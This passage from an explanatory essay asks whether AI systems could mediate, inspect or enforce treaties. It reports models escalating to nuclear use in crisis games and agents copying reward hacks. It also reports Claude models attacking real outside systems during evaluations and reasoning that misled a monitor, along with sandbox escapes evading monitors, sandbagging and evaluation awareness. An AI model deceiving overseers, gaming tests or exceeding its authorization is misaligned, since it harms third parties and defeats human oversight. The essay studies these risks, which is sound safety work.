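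*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) is more sceptical. It argues that the case for catastrophe needs a strong version of the convergence claim, which neither the leading informal argument nor the mathematical theorems about power-seeking establish. An AI could, for example, find extra computing power useful, ask for it, and accept a refusal. To conclude that it would overthrow humanity, one has to show that it would want much more power, be willing to use illegitimate means, and expect to succeed.

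The sceptics are right that wrong aims don't automatically lead to a takeover. An AI inspector that answers one question before technicians wipe its memory has little opportunity to use power, and probably no reason to plan for next year. According to Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers*, even a classic reward-seeker aims for a high score on its current task, so it might have no long-term plan. The sceptics' objection is much less reassuring about a guardian. Goertzel's version would pursue goals in the world for up to 200 years and have an army of robots, so its builders would be supplying most of the conditions on Carlsmith's list.

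### No second try

Governments can reject a bad treaty proposed by a mediator or renegotiate it later, but developers can't retrain an AI after it takes over the world. Carlsmith considers the core difficulty to be predicting how an AI will behave once it can take over, using only evidence from situations in which it could not.

He doesn't think this makes success impossible. People can be confident that a friend won't shoot them, even if the friend has never held a gun. Astronauts landed safely on the Moon on the first attempt, after engineers had run many tests under similar conditions. Tests of an AI may be less reliable, though, because an AI with hidden aims might behave well in them so that people would trust it with more power.

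Even if the first AI is safe, developers will replace it with newer ones, which must be safe too. Suppose each new version has an independent 1% chance of a catastrophic failure. Over 50 versions, the chance of at least one failure is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 40%.

Some mistakes by weaker systems would also be irreversible. If an AI inspector clears a laboratory that then releases a pathogen, nobody can undo the deaths. But the inspector would have failed to prevent a disaster that other people caused, and they might have caused it even without the inspector.

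### When is the risk worth taking?

Refusing an AI's help is also risky. Carlsmith particularly emphasizes what he calls transition benefits, the ways capable AI could help people get safely through the arrival of still more powerful AI. These include better governance, better coordination and protection against other urgent dangers. He would give up these benefits if safety required it, but doubts that a world without them would necessarily stay safe.

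Suppose the chance of a catastrophic engineered pandemic is 10% without the AI and 2% with a working one. Let p be the chance that the AI itself fails catastrophically. If it does fail, the catastrophe has happened. If it doesn't, which has probability 1 − p, the remaining 2% risk still applies. The total risk with the AI is therefore

p + 0.02(1 − p) = 0.02 + 0.98p.

The total risk is below 10% only if 0.98p is less than 0.08, so p must be less than about 8.2%. In general, if the risk is *a* without the AI and *b* with an AI that works, the AI reduces the total risk only when p is less than (*a* − *b*)/(1 − *b*).

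| Risk without the AI | Risk with a working AI | Highest acceptable chance that the AI fails |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2% | 8.2% |
| 10% | 8% | 2.2% |
| 3% | 2% | 1.0% |
| 50% | 2% | 49% |

The rule counts the two kinds of catastrophe as equally bad. If permanently losing control to an AI is five times as bad as the pandemic, the limit in the first row falls from 8.2% to about 1.6%.

Nobody can yet estimate the inputs with confidence. The risk without the AI depends on future biotechnology and on how many people would use it to kill, and past attacks are weak evidence about either. The risk with a working AI depends on how well a system that doesn't exist would catch plotters who were trying to evade it. The AI's own chance of failure is probably the hardest to estimate, because it depends on what aims training produces and whether the AI would act on them once it was powerful. To show with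 95% confidence that this chance is below 8.2%, testers would need 36 independent trials without a failure, each run under conditions where the AI really could take over.

Rough estimates can still help compare proposals. Suppose a guardian would cut the pandemic risk to 2% but has a 5% chance of failing catastrophically, for a total risk of 6.9%. A mediator that helped governments agree on inspections might cut the pandemic risk only to 6% but have a 0.5% chance of causing a catastrophe, for a total of about 6.5%. The governments would be safer with the mediator, even though the guardian's 5% chance of failure is well within the 8.2% limit.

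## How do present AI systems behave in crises, shared-resource games and teams?

No existing AI could serve as guardian of the world, so nobody can measure how often one would fail. But researchers have watched current models lead countries through simulated crises, compete for scarce resources and work in teams. In 2026, some models broke into real computer systems during security tests. This evidence is most relevant to AI mediators and inspectors, which governments could build from similar models.

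### Simulated nuclear crises

In an early test in 2024, Rivera and colleagues had language models govern invented nations, with options ranging from trade agreements to nuclear attack. Another model worked out the consequences. Peaceful moves were more common than hostile ones, but most models escalated, often suddenly, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* describes a 2025 study of 12 later models with similar results, including nuclear strikes that violated a supervisor's orders. Much stronger models have since replaced the models in both studies.

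In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash lead rival nuclear superpowers in 21 games. On each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, announced an intention and then privately chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. Both sides moved at once, with options ranging from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. To imitate accidents, the simulation sometimes replaced a move with a more aggressive one, and only the side making the move knew.

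Claude used tactical nuclear weapons in 86% of its games, Gemini in 79% and GPT-5.2 in 64%. All-out nuclear war was much rarer. Gemini chose it once, and GPT-5.2 reached it twice, but only because simulated accidents made its already extreme moves worse. No model chose any of the eight concessions available, even when it was losing.

GPT-5.2 rarely used nuclear weapons in games without a deadline, and it lost all four of its games of this kind against the other models. When there was a deadline, it used nuclear weapons in every game and won six out of eight. Someone who tested it only in open-ended crises would have thought it restrained, possibly too restrained. A treaty crisis is likely to have a deadline, such as the date by which a secret weapon will be ready.

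Some of this aggression came from the way Payne set up the games. The instructions gave one country a leader who liked taking risks, and some scenarios included a warning that an opportunity might not come again. Only some scenarios had deadlines, so other features of those scenarios may explain part of GPT-5.2's change. The sample is also small. Each model played 14 times, counting both sides when it faced a copy of itself, so the difference between Claude's 86% and Gemini's 79% is a single game.

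Models appeared less hawkish in other simulations. *LLMs as Strategic Actors* (Solopova, Skorik et al., 2026) compared six models with human results in four simulations of real-world crises. The models' choices were similar to people's at first and diverged in later rounds, but the models mostly justified them by appealing to stability and cooperation. The game itself may therefore explain much of the hawkishness of Payne's players.

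*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) tried harder to separate a model's tendencies from the effects of a question's wording. International relations experts wrote 151 scenarios, and eight models answered every version of each scenario five times, with the options in random order, giving about 380,000 answers. In the scenarios about escalation, the share of answers recommending a nuclear threat or nuclear use ranged from 8% for ERNIE 4.5 to 23% for GLM-4.7. Nearly all of those GLM-4.7 answers recommended a threat rather than use.

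More importantly, the models' answers were unstable. They gave the same answer all five times to only 43% of the escalation prompts, so a minister who asked once could easily mistake a chance result for the answer the model usually gives. Seven of the eight models also chose nuclear options most often when advising North Korea. Jensen and colleagues had no way to judge whether that is sound strategy for North Korea, but a mediator that expects one party to make threats may treat that party differently from the start.

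Even the language of the prompt can affect whether a model recommends a nuclear strike. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) tested nine models on the last round of a fixed conflict in which only the model's side had nuclear weapons, varying only the language. Some models recommended a strike far less often in Japanese than in English. Several had refused to answer when asked directly whether to launch, but all nine took part when the same decision was presented as a move in an academic game.

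These tests also leave out much of real diplomacy, in which negotiators can invent options, conceal what they want and change the rules, and governments pursue several goals at once. Pozniak and Sania (2026) screened 79,954 research records for *The Foreign Policy AI Evaluation Gap* and found only 12 papers that tested AI on statecraft, seven of which used substitutes such as the board game *Diplomacy*. They criticize existing tests for seldom covering how the parties built trust or whether their terms would last. Governments may have better tests that they keep secret, and the screening relied on titles and abstracts, but the public evidence does not show how well an AI would help a foreign ministry through a real crisis.

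### Sharing something scarce

Many agreements protect a shared resource. In 2024, Piatti and colleagues used a fishing game to test whether AI agents could do the same. Five agents share a lake that can hold 100 tons of fish. Each month they decide how much to catch, and the fish they leave double, up to 100 tons. If each agent takes 10 tons, the remaining 50 grow back to 100, and they can keep fishing forever. If each takes 15, the remaining 25 grow back to only 50, and the same catch a month later would empty the lake. Most models available at the time exhausted the resource.

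In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026) tested newer models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6, on more practical conflicts. Their 77 scenarios involved people competing for a computing budget, a place in a software release, clinic appointments, or a say in a group order or booking. In some runs, a single AI coordinator served everyone. In others, each person had a separate agent, and the agents could talk to each other. The teams of agents did worse than the single coordinator in all four settings.

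The gap was especially large for the computing budget, where 4 to 16 researchers wanted to run more jobs than the budget allowed. With Opus 5, the coordinator achieved 64% of the best possible result, while the team achieved 30%, or 7% when its agents couldn't talk. Many agents in the larger teams did nothing. With Claude Sonnet 5, the share of agents that ever acted fell from 66% in teams of four to 10% in teams of sixteen. GPT and Qwen agents cancelled or shrank other people's jobs without consent about four to seven times per run, while Opus 5's agents never did.

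The clinic teams often failed to use information they had. In some scenarios, the facts showing that a patient was urgent arrived over several calls. In 80% of the cases where Opus 5's team failed to book an urgent patient in time, at least one agent knew every relevant fact by the end. Paliskara and colleagues then told the agents to book urgent patients for the same day, to act on what other callers told them, and to finish the booking before ending the call. Success across all the clinic scenarios rose from 70.5% to 95.3%, compared with 84.3% for the coordinator. The instructions therefore prevented much of the failure, but they were specific to the clinic, and someone had to know what had gone wrong before writing them.

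These results suggest that a single mediator that hears every party works better than a group of delegates coordinating among themselves. The evidence is weaker for enemies than for colleagues. The mediator did well partly because everyone told it honestly what they wanted, which rival states would not do.

Identical agents also tend to make the same choice, which is a problem when they need to split up. *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) describes nine agents choosing between two services, one able to complete six jobs and the other two. The agents complete eight jobs if they split up well, but only six if they all pick the larger service, which looks like the sensible choice. If each agent chose at random, with an 81% chance of picking the larger service, they would average about 7.3. Similarly, nine copies of one AI inspector might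 all visit the most suspicious site and leave the second most suspicious uninspected.

Exchanging simple messages can make agents' choices more stable. *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (Lorè, Zhu and Heydari, 2026) tested pairs of models over ten rounds of several games, including the Prisoner's Dilemma. Without messages, players changed their action from one round to the next 63.8% of the time. When each player could send one non-binding sentence before every round, this fell to 18.9%, and the pairs more often settled on the action that was good for both.

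The improvement probably came more from the quirks of the four small models tested than from diplomacy. Without messages, two of the models switched back and forth more than 90% of the time, even in a game that gave them no reason to switch. Steady behavior at low stakes is also a poor guide to behavior at high stakes. In Payne's crises, Claude Sonnet 4 did what it had announced 84% of the time at low levels of escalation, but at middle levels it went further than it had announced 70% of the time.

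### Nobody's job

A government that divides an AI's work among several agents to make it safer may get worse conduct instead. In *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared teams of agents with a single agent on 12 consulting and software tasks. The teams achieved more of their business goals but were worse at following the standards of conduct that developers had trained into each agent.

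*Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) looked for the reason. In one task, agents built a program to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program had to catch at least 95% of cases while keeping average spending to no more than $1,000 per patient. No program could do both, so the agents had to choose how much safety to give up. Either one agent did everything, or a manager divided the work among eight programmers.

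Programs built by teams of Claude Mythos Preview caught a share of sepsis cases 59 percentage points lower than programs it built alone. For Claude Opus 4.7, the difference was 36 points. On a second task, building a news recommender that should avoid misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap between team and solo results of the five models tested, at 3 points. A good result on one team task is therefore weak evidence of a good result on another, and stronger models don't reliably make safer teams.

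Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility, in which each member does its own part and leaves the whole to the others. Teams were less likely than single agents to test the finished program on patient data, to notice the harm it would do, and to try to fix it. Statistically, those three differences accounted for 84% of the sepsis gap, but they explained the gap on the news task less well.

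Giving the agents a group chat did not reliably help, and neither did having them review one another's work, even when the reviewers had instructions to look for safety problems. The best remedy was to make one agent responsible for the safety of the whole system, with authority to change anyone's work, and to have the manager write down the safety requirements at the start. All the agents were Claude models, so other developers' models may respond differently.

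### Cheating that spreads

One agent's bad behavior can also spread to its teammates. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, most of them copies of one model, GPT-5.6 Luna. Each agent had to solve a programming problem with one faulty test that no correct program could pass. The instructions forbade writing code just to get past a test and told agents to report any task they couldn't complete as specified. Agents in teams could read a record of their teammates' submissions.

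| What the agent saw | Share that cheated |
|---|---|
| Nothing, because it worked alone | 7% |
| Only honest work by teammates | 4% |
| A teammate's cheat, marked as accepted | 94% |
| The same kind of cheat, with a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance | 68% |
| A cheat that an AI reviewer had almost always rejected | 34% |

The rows come from different experiments, so small differences between them mean little. The last row is the most worrying for anyone who wants AI systems to police one another. The reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but a third of the agents who then saw the cheat cheated too. They may have learned a working method from seeing it.

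Cheating also spread through networks of 256 agents in which each could see the work of six neighbors. Of the agents with a cheating neighbor, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others. Warnings from honest agents helped mainly when they came early. After a warning, 20% of agents copied a cheat that had not yet been accepted, compared with 82% when the system had already accepted it.

Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. But Vaid cites another 2026 study in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5, so choosing a particular developer doesn't guarantee that a model won't copy cheats. All the tasks were programming problems, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments. None of the agents in the large networks cheated when they moved on to a second problem.

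A treaty's AI inspectors may make the same mistakes if they run on similar models, and seeing one another's verdicts could make this worse. Suppose three AI inspectors check the same site in turn, and each would wrongly clear a violation 7% of the time if it worked alone. If they judge independently, all three clear the violation in about 0.03% of cases. If each can see the earlier verdicts and repeats a wrong clearance 94% of the time, all three clear it in 0.07 × 0.94 × 0.94, or about 6% of cases, which is 180 times as often. The 7% and 94% rates come from programming tests, and the rates in real inspections might be very different. Still, the states have good reason to keep each inspector from seeing the others' verdicts until it has given its own. They should also make one person or system responsible for the whole inspection, since *Aligning AI Teams* suggests that mutual review is no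 substitute for this.

### Break-ins during tests

The worst outcome in all of these experiments was a bad score, but in four incidents disclosed in 2026, Claude models caused or could have caused real damage. Each model was told to attack a fictional target in a cybersecurity exercise and that it had no internet access. However, a configuration error had connected the models to the real internet, and they entered the systems of outside organizations.

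Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published in July, disclosed three incidents in which models attacked real targets during evaluations. The company, which develops Claude, thought at the time that the models had done so because they believed the targets were part of the exercise. In September, Anthropic published a fuller assessment that added a fourth incident and partly withdrew this explanation, because the company had relied too heavily on the models' stated beliefs.

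In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 repeatedly described its surroundings as a simulation while it placed a malicious software package in a public library, and 15 outside systems installed the package. Anthropic later showed the same evidence, one piece at a time, to other copies of the model, which judged 79% of the pieces to be signs of a real system. During the incident, the model had plainly acknowledged such signs in about 1% of its actions. Stronger hints that the internet was real made it more willing to admit possible harm but did not change what it did. It abandoned its original route only when told unambiguously that the system in front of it was real.

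The other models went wrong in different ways:

- Claude Opus 4.7 recognized that its target was a real company, but assumed it was allowed to attack because the company shared a name with the fictional one.
- An unreleased research model checked whether the internet was real and wrongly concluded that it was a complete replica. It stopped when it discovered the mistake, though in most reruns it carried on.
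- An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it had been unable to abandon its task.

Anthropic calls the two recurring faults biased reasoning and recklessness. It found no sign that the models had hidden their actions, worked with other agents or pursued any goal beyond the exercise. The incidents are therefore poor evidence of a secret bid for power, but better evidence of a more ordinary danger, that an AI will interpret facts in ways that favor finishing its task.

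Newer models do better, but not well enough to dismiss the problem. In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident, that model took a severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1. The newer models did so only after stating that the situation was fake, which it was, so nobody can be sure how they would act in a real one. The problem also doesn't depend entirely on accidental internet access. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a separate test in which the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, deliberately put Mythos 5 online and the model again took unauthorized actions.

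Anthropic ran a test that matters a great deal for plans in which one AI watches another. It checked whether an AI monitor designed to catch sabotage and recklessness would have noticed what Mythos 5 was doing. The monitor flagged only about 1% of the actions, because Mythos 5's written reasoning led it to conclude that everything was simulated. When the monitor could see the actions but not the reasoning, it flagged about half.

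### What this means for a mediator, an inspector and an enforcer

When a model acts as a mediator, the instability of its answers matters more than any particular recommendation. Two governments that consulted the same model in different languages might get different advice about the same dispute, and each would think the advice was neutral. In *Worse Together*, teams of Claude agents also made claims about people that their information didn't support in more than half of the group bookings and orders they handled. A mediator that invented a concession in this way could wreck a negotiation.

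The Mythos 5 incident should worry designers of AI inspectors most. An inspector that concludes early in a large body of evidence that a site is compliant may explain away what it finds later. Its individual findings might be sound even though its overall conclusion is wrong. Fresh copies of the inspector that each see only one document could help expose this error, but they would miss violations that show up only when documents are compared.

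Recklessness and deadlines are most dangerous in the case of an enforcer, because it would act under pressure and could do irreversible harm. A cheating state might also try to convince it that a real violation was part of an exercise, or that an exercise was real. The crisis games are weaker evidence about enforcers than their headlines suggest, because their rates of nuclear use depend on the scenarios, and GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash are no longer the strongest models. The 2024 fishing results and the small models' erratic switching are even weaker evidence about the systems a government would use today.

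But some effects of wording are not artefacts. If a model launches a strike in English and holds back in Japanese, neither answer shows its true preference, and it may not have one. An enforcer would receive reports from frightened officials, in several languages and close to a deadline, and some of those officials would choose their words to get the result they wanted.

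## What evidence would show that such an AI can be trusted?

Before relying on an AI to inspect or enforce a treaty, a government would want to know whether the AI is competent, whether it has the aims its developers intended, and whether both will remain true once it has real power. Competence is the easiest to test, because testers can set problems whose answers they already know.

Anthropic tested Claude Mythos 5.2, which it released in November 2026, by checking whether the model could rediscover 1,829 software flaws that others had published. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the model found 89.6% of them, compared with 81.3% for Claude Opus 5.5. An AI inspector could take a similar test, in which experts hide violations in the records of imaginary vaccine plants and count how many it finds.

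Skill is harder to measure on tasks whose results a tester can't check. METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI models, judged Mythos 5.2 a substantial step above the previous version on verifiable tasks. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, quotes Anthropic's account of a biology exercise in which the model was very capable at reviewing literature and running analyses, but overestimated how novel small variations on existing work were. Deciding how harshly to punish a treaty violation is more like judging novelty than finding known bugs.

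An AI might also do badly on a test on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (2025) discusses this possibility. Because of it, a poor score doesn't show that an AI lacks an ability, although a good score does show that it has one. Sandbagging is therefore less of a problem when testing whether an AI inspector can do its assigned work than when testing whether it could do anything dangerous outside that work.

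### Lance Armstrong and King Lear

In *AI Safety Seems Hard to Measure*, Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, wishes that AI safety research were more like car safety research. Engineers can crash a test car and get a fairly good idea of what would happen in a real crash. He gives several reasons why testing an AI is different, and two of them explain why an AI's good behavior in tests is such weak evidence of its aims or of how it would use power.

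Karnofsky names one problem after the cyclist Lance Armstrong, who won the Tour de France seven times and seemed unusually clean while many of his rivals failed drug tests. Investigators later concluded that he had used drugs throughout his career and had led a sophisticated operation to hide it. Similarly, if developers catch an AI falsifying results, change its training, and then catch it less often, the AI may have become more honest or better at deceiving them. It may also have learned to deceive only when nobody is likely to notice. Karnofsky thinks such an AI could be useful if audits were frequent enough.

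The other problem, named after King Lear, is that an AI may behave well while people can retrain it or shut it down, and differently once they can't. In Shakespeare's play, Lear gives his kingdom to the two daughters who flatter him and learns what they think of him only after he has given up the throne. Volkswagen's diesel engines similarly turned on their full emissions controls only in laboratory tests, and emitted up to 40 times more nitrogen oxide on the road. Karnofsky guesses that regulators found out by testing cars on the road and working out how the cheating device operated. The equivalent of a road test for an AI enforcer would be to give it the power and see what it did.

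Both problems can arise even if the AI isn't plotting anything. *High-level hopes for AI alignment*, also by Karnofsky, borrows an analogy from the researcher Ajeya Cotra, in which an eight-year-old inherits a trillion-dollar company and has to choose an adult to run it. Some applicants are saints, some are schemers, and some are sycophants who only want to please the child in the short run. All three types can do well in an interview. The reward-seeking models that Højmark and colleagues studied are most like the sycophants.

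### How many clean trials are enough?

Suppose an AI fails each trial independently with probability p. Its chance of passing n trials in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. Testers who see no failures in n trials can rule out, with 95% confidence, any failure rate that would have made that result less than 5% likely. When p is small, (1 − p)ⁿ is close to e^(−pn), which falls to 0.05 when pn is about 3. The upper bound on the failure rate is therefore about 3/n.

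Testers need about 3,000 trials without a failure to support a claim that an AI fails less than once in 1,000 trials. One failure among the 3,000 raises the upper bound on the failure rate to about 1.6 in 1,000, and testers would then need roughly 1,700 more failure-free trials to bring it back to 1 in 1,000.

The rule works only if the trials are independent and representative of the real job. If the 3,000 trials are minor variations on 30 stories, and the AI treats every version of a story alike, the testers have in effect run only 30 trials and can claim only that the failure rate is below about 10%. In the extreme case, the AI recognises every test and behaves well whenever it does. The 3,000 clean results are then no better evidence of how it behaves outside tests than a single clean result, which would support only the claim that the failure rate is below 95%.

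Random testing can also miss rare but catastrophic failures. Imagine an AI enforcer that handles routine cases perfectly but always fails when a nuclear power faces defeat, which happens in one case out of 10,000. A random sample of 3,000 cases has a 74% chance of containing no such crisis. The testers would then correctly report a failure rate below one in 1,000, but the failure they missed could cause a nuclear war. They could add more crises to the sample, but they would have to invent them, and nobody could check whether the invented ones were realistic because no AI has ever held that kind of power in a crisis.

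A large number of records can also make a problem look rarer than it is. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search of about 481 million transcripts of Anthropic's models' activity. The search found only the four break-ins Anthropic had already identified, or about one in 120 million transcripts. But three of the four came from roughly 141,000 cybersecurity test runs in which Anthropic believed a model could have reached the internet. That is one in 47,000, and the rate would be higher still among runs in which the model actually had internet access. All four happened in tests built by the same partner, so they were hardly independent.

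### When the AI suspects a test

An AI has evaluation awareness when it recognizes or suspects that it is being tested. Apollo Research (2026) warns that a model capable of deception could use this awareness to appear harmless in tests and behave differently once deployed. Three studies of Anthropic's latest model show how common evaluation awareness has become, though they measure different things.

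The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested Mythos 5.2 before its release and found that in 96% of runs the model considered whether it was being evaluated, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the institute's December findings. This doesn't mean the model was sure it was being evaluated or acted on the possibility.

Anthropic's figure comes closer to measuring an effect on behavior. An AI investigator examined the model's internal activity in audit transcripts, and an AI judge found that awareness of a test had influenced a real choice in 43% of them, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. But cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, complains that the company gives little or no estimate of how the model's behavior changed, or even in which direction.

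The third is a small experiment by peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*. Fable 5.2 is the same model as Mythos 5.2 with stricter safeguards. It cheated in 34% of runs on a task designed to tempt it into cheating. Adding one sentence that described the task as part of a benchmark measuring agents' behavior reduced the rate to 7%. The same sentence barely affected Fable 5.1, whose rate went from 57% to 53%. Peralice did the work in a couple of days, calls it very tentative, and tested the sentence on only one task. Still, a tester who had used only the version with the added sentence would have reported a cheating rate about a fifth of the rate without it.

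Suppose two states think there is a 10% chance that an AI has a hidden aim. An AI with a hidden aim recognises 96% of tests and behaves perfectly in them, but misbehaves in half of the rest. (The 96% figure is borrowed from AISI for illustration.) It therefore passes any one test with probability 0.98, and 20 in a row with probability 0.67. An AI without a hidden aim always passes. After 20 clean tests, the chance of a hidden aim has fallen only from 10% to 6.9%. If the AI could never recognise a test, the same 20 results would have reduced that chance to about one in ten million.

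Testers have already met this problem. Ivanov quotes the published assessment of an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, in which Apollo Research found no egregious misalignment. But the model showed so much awareness of being tested that Apollo didn't think it could learn much about the model's alignment without substantial further experiments. Testers can't get around this just by asking the model whether it thinks it is being tested, because, as *Probing Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) points out, such a question is itself a sign of a test.

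Bad conduct in tests is more informative than good conduct. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) studied the AISI test in which Mythos 5 attacked real people outside the exercise. In reruns, the model often argued on invalid grounds that its targets were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. The researchers recommend treating misconduct as important evidence even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. When newer models behave better, it is harder to establish why. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether newer models behaved better than Mythos 5 because of better training or because they recognized the test.

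### Low risk, and better at escaping

Anthropic rates the risk of catastrophe from misalignment in Mythos 5.2 as low, and Mowshowitz tentatively agrees. Anthropic had rated this risk as "very low" for its models until the break-ins of 2026 made it less certain. Pogorelec reports that in tests with a deliberately weakened sandbox (an isolated environment that limits what a model can reach), Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside it in 3.1% of scenarios. The rate was 3.3% for Opus 5.5 and 39% for Mythos 5.

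AISI's results look much worse at first sight. Researchers had models try to escape simulated sandboxes while a monitor watched their actions but not their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, 45% of Mythos 5.2's attempts succeeded without raising an alarm, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. The rate was 32% for an unidentified newer model code-named DERWENT. These figures exclude runs in which the model refused to try, which made up 64% of Mythos 5.2's total. If it refused equally often in the weakest sandbox, about 16% of all its runs there ended in an undetected escape. AISI tested a version with its safeguards off, and the monitor caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complicated actions.

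Anthropic measured what the model tends to do, while AISI measured what it can do when asked. Both sets of figures can be right, and together they mean the low rating depends more than before on the model's tendencies. If those tendencies differ in some untested situation, a monitor that checks only actions is now less likely to catch the difference.

### Reading what it writes

Current models usually write out their reasoning before they act, and an overseer can read it. O'Neill and colleagues used this reasoning to count lies in their board game. Written reasoning can reveal a plan before the model carries it out, or show that a model did the right thing for the wrong reason.

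Reading a model's written reasoning misses whatever the model works out without writing. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports AISI's finding that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could solve, without written working, mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The limit for earlier models was about six minutes. Recent models are also better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when told to, though they struggle to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. AISI doesn't say how often they do this in ordinary use. In May 2026, *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues) drew on 25 expert interviews to warn that oversight might get harder. By December, some of the properties relevant to oversight were weakening faster than AISI had anticipated.

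Written reasoning is still useful. 凤凰网科技 also covers OpenAI's report that some of its agents tried to tamper with records of their own runs. Their reasoning stayed transparent while they did it, so a reader could have caught them. But OpenAI also found that agents wrote noticeably less reasoning once they knew a monitor was watching.

Developers can make a model's written reasoning less reliable as evidence by training on it. Baker, Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI showed this in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (2025). They trained a model on coding tasks that it could pass by cheating, and penalised it when a second model found a plan to cheat in its reasoning. The model learned to leave such plans out of its reasoning but still cheated at a significant rate. Anyone who read only the reasoning would have thought the cheating had stopped.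 The researchers therefore recommend against applying strong training pressure directly to a model's reasoning.

Written reasoning can also mislead an overseer without hiding anything, as when Mythos 5's statements that everything was simulated reassured its monitor.

### Looking inside the network

Interpretability research tries to explain a model's behavior from the activity inside its neural network. One common tool is a probe, a small program trained to recognise the pattern of activity associated with a concept, such as "this is a test". Probes don't rely on what the model says. When Anthropic examined Mythos 5 in this way, the results indicated that the model was aware, while taking some reckless actions, that they were transgressive. The company also found that the model was sometimes aware of being tested without putting it into words.

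Researchers can then also interfere with a pattern, as Anthropic did when it suppressed the internal signs of test awareness in Opus 4.6. If a model behaves just as well after this, its good conduct probably doesn't depend on thinking it is being watched. If it behaves worse, the size of the change is roughly what cheema wants Anthropic to report for Mythos 5.2.

A probe can detect that an AI is thinking about deception without showing that it aims to deceive. An honest AI inspector looking for forged production records might set off a deception probe constantly, because its job requires thinking about deception. Researchers also have no confirmed example of a powerful AI with a secret plan, so they can't calibrate their tools on one. *AI safety at the frontier paper highlights of December 2025* includes a study showing that training can enable models to evade probes they have never encountered.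 As with written reasoning, developers who retrained every model that looked bad on a probe might end up selecting one that passed without being trustworthy. Karnofsky thinks an AI would find it harder to fake its internal activity than its behavior. He put the chance of "basic mind-reading", which would detect deception or unintended aims, at about 50% if transformative AI was less than a decade away.

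### Blind audits

An auditing game measures how good the auditors are. One team gives a model a hidden aim, and the auditors try to find it.

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks and colleagues (2025) trained a model to exploit flaws in the automated graders used in training. It learned to do whatever it believed these graders favored, including things it had never been rewarded for. Four teams then tried to discover this aim. Three succeeded, using the model's internals and training data as well as ordinary questioning. The fourth could only question the model, and failed.

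Later audits have been less encouraging. In December 2025, UK AISI published a game that tested ten ways to detect sandbagging, and the auditors could not reliably tell the sandbagging models from the honest ones. Further training on the task brought out the hidden ability, but it sometimes improved the honest models too. Lamerton and Roger's auditors, like the fourth team, did badly when they could only question a model. Apollo Research therefore argues that outside evaluators need deeper access, including to a model's internals.

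Audits are valuable because they give an estimate of how often a method works. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model has a hidden aim, and auditors find 75% of such aims and never raise a false alarm. A clean audit then lowers the chance to 2.7%. But the 75% comes from three successes in four attempts, which is consistent with a true success rate between about 20% and 99%. Researchers also planted those aims on purpose, and an aim that arises by accident in training may be vaguer or more deeply mixed with useful skills. If auditors find accidental aims only half as often, a clean audit lowers the chance only to 6.5%.

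### Joining the evidence

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Operators of nuclear plants and railways have long written them. The writer starts with a main claim, divides it into smaller ones, and says what supports each. A critic can then dispute a particular step instead of arguing about whether the system seems safe.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, takes much the same approach. Its argument about misalignment has eight numbered claims, including that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities and that the expected harm from known misalignment is low. The third claim is that unknown, severe misalignment across all of a model's behavior is "very unlikely". Four lines of evidence support this claim: experience with earlier models, experiments with training designed to produce misalignment,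 a review of the actual training, and an assessment of the finished model. Each line of evidence alone shows only that such misalignment is "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely".

Several weak lines of evidence can together be strong if they are independent. Suppose the odds of such misalignment start at 1 to 1 and each line divides them by three. Four lines would bring the odds to 1 to 81, or about a 1.2% chance. But two of those lines, experience with earlier models and the assessment of the new one, probably both depend on tests that a model might recognise. If recognition made both worthless, the other two lines would leave a 10% chance. Anthropic lists as a limitation of its argument that models may recognise tests more often than it believes.

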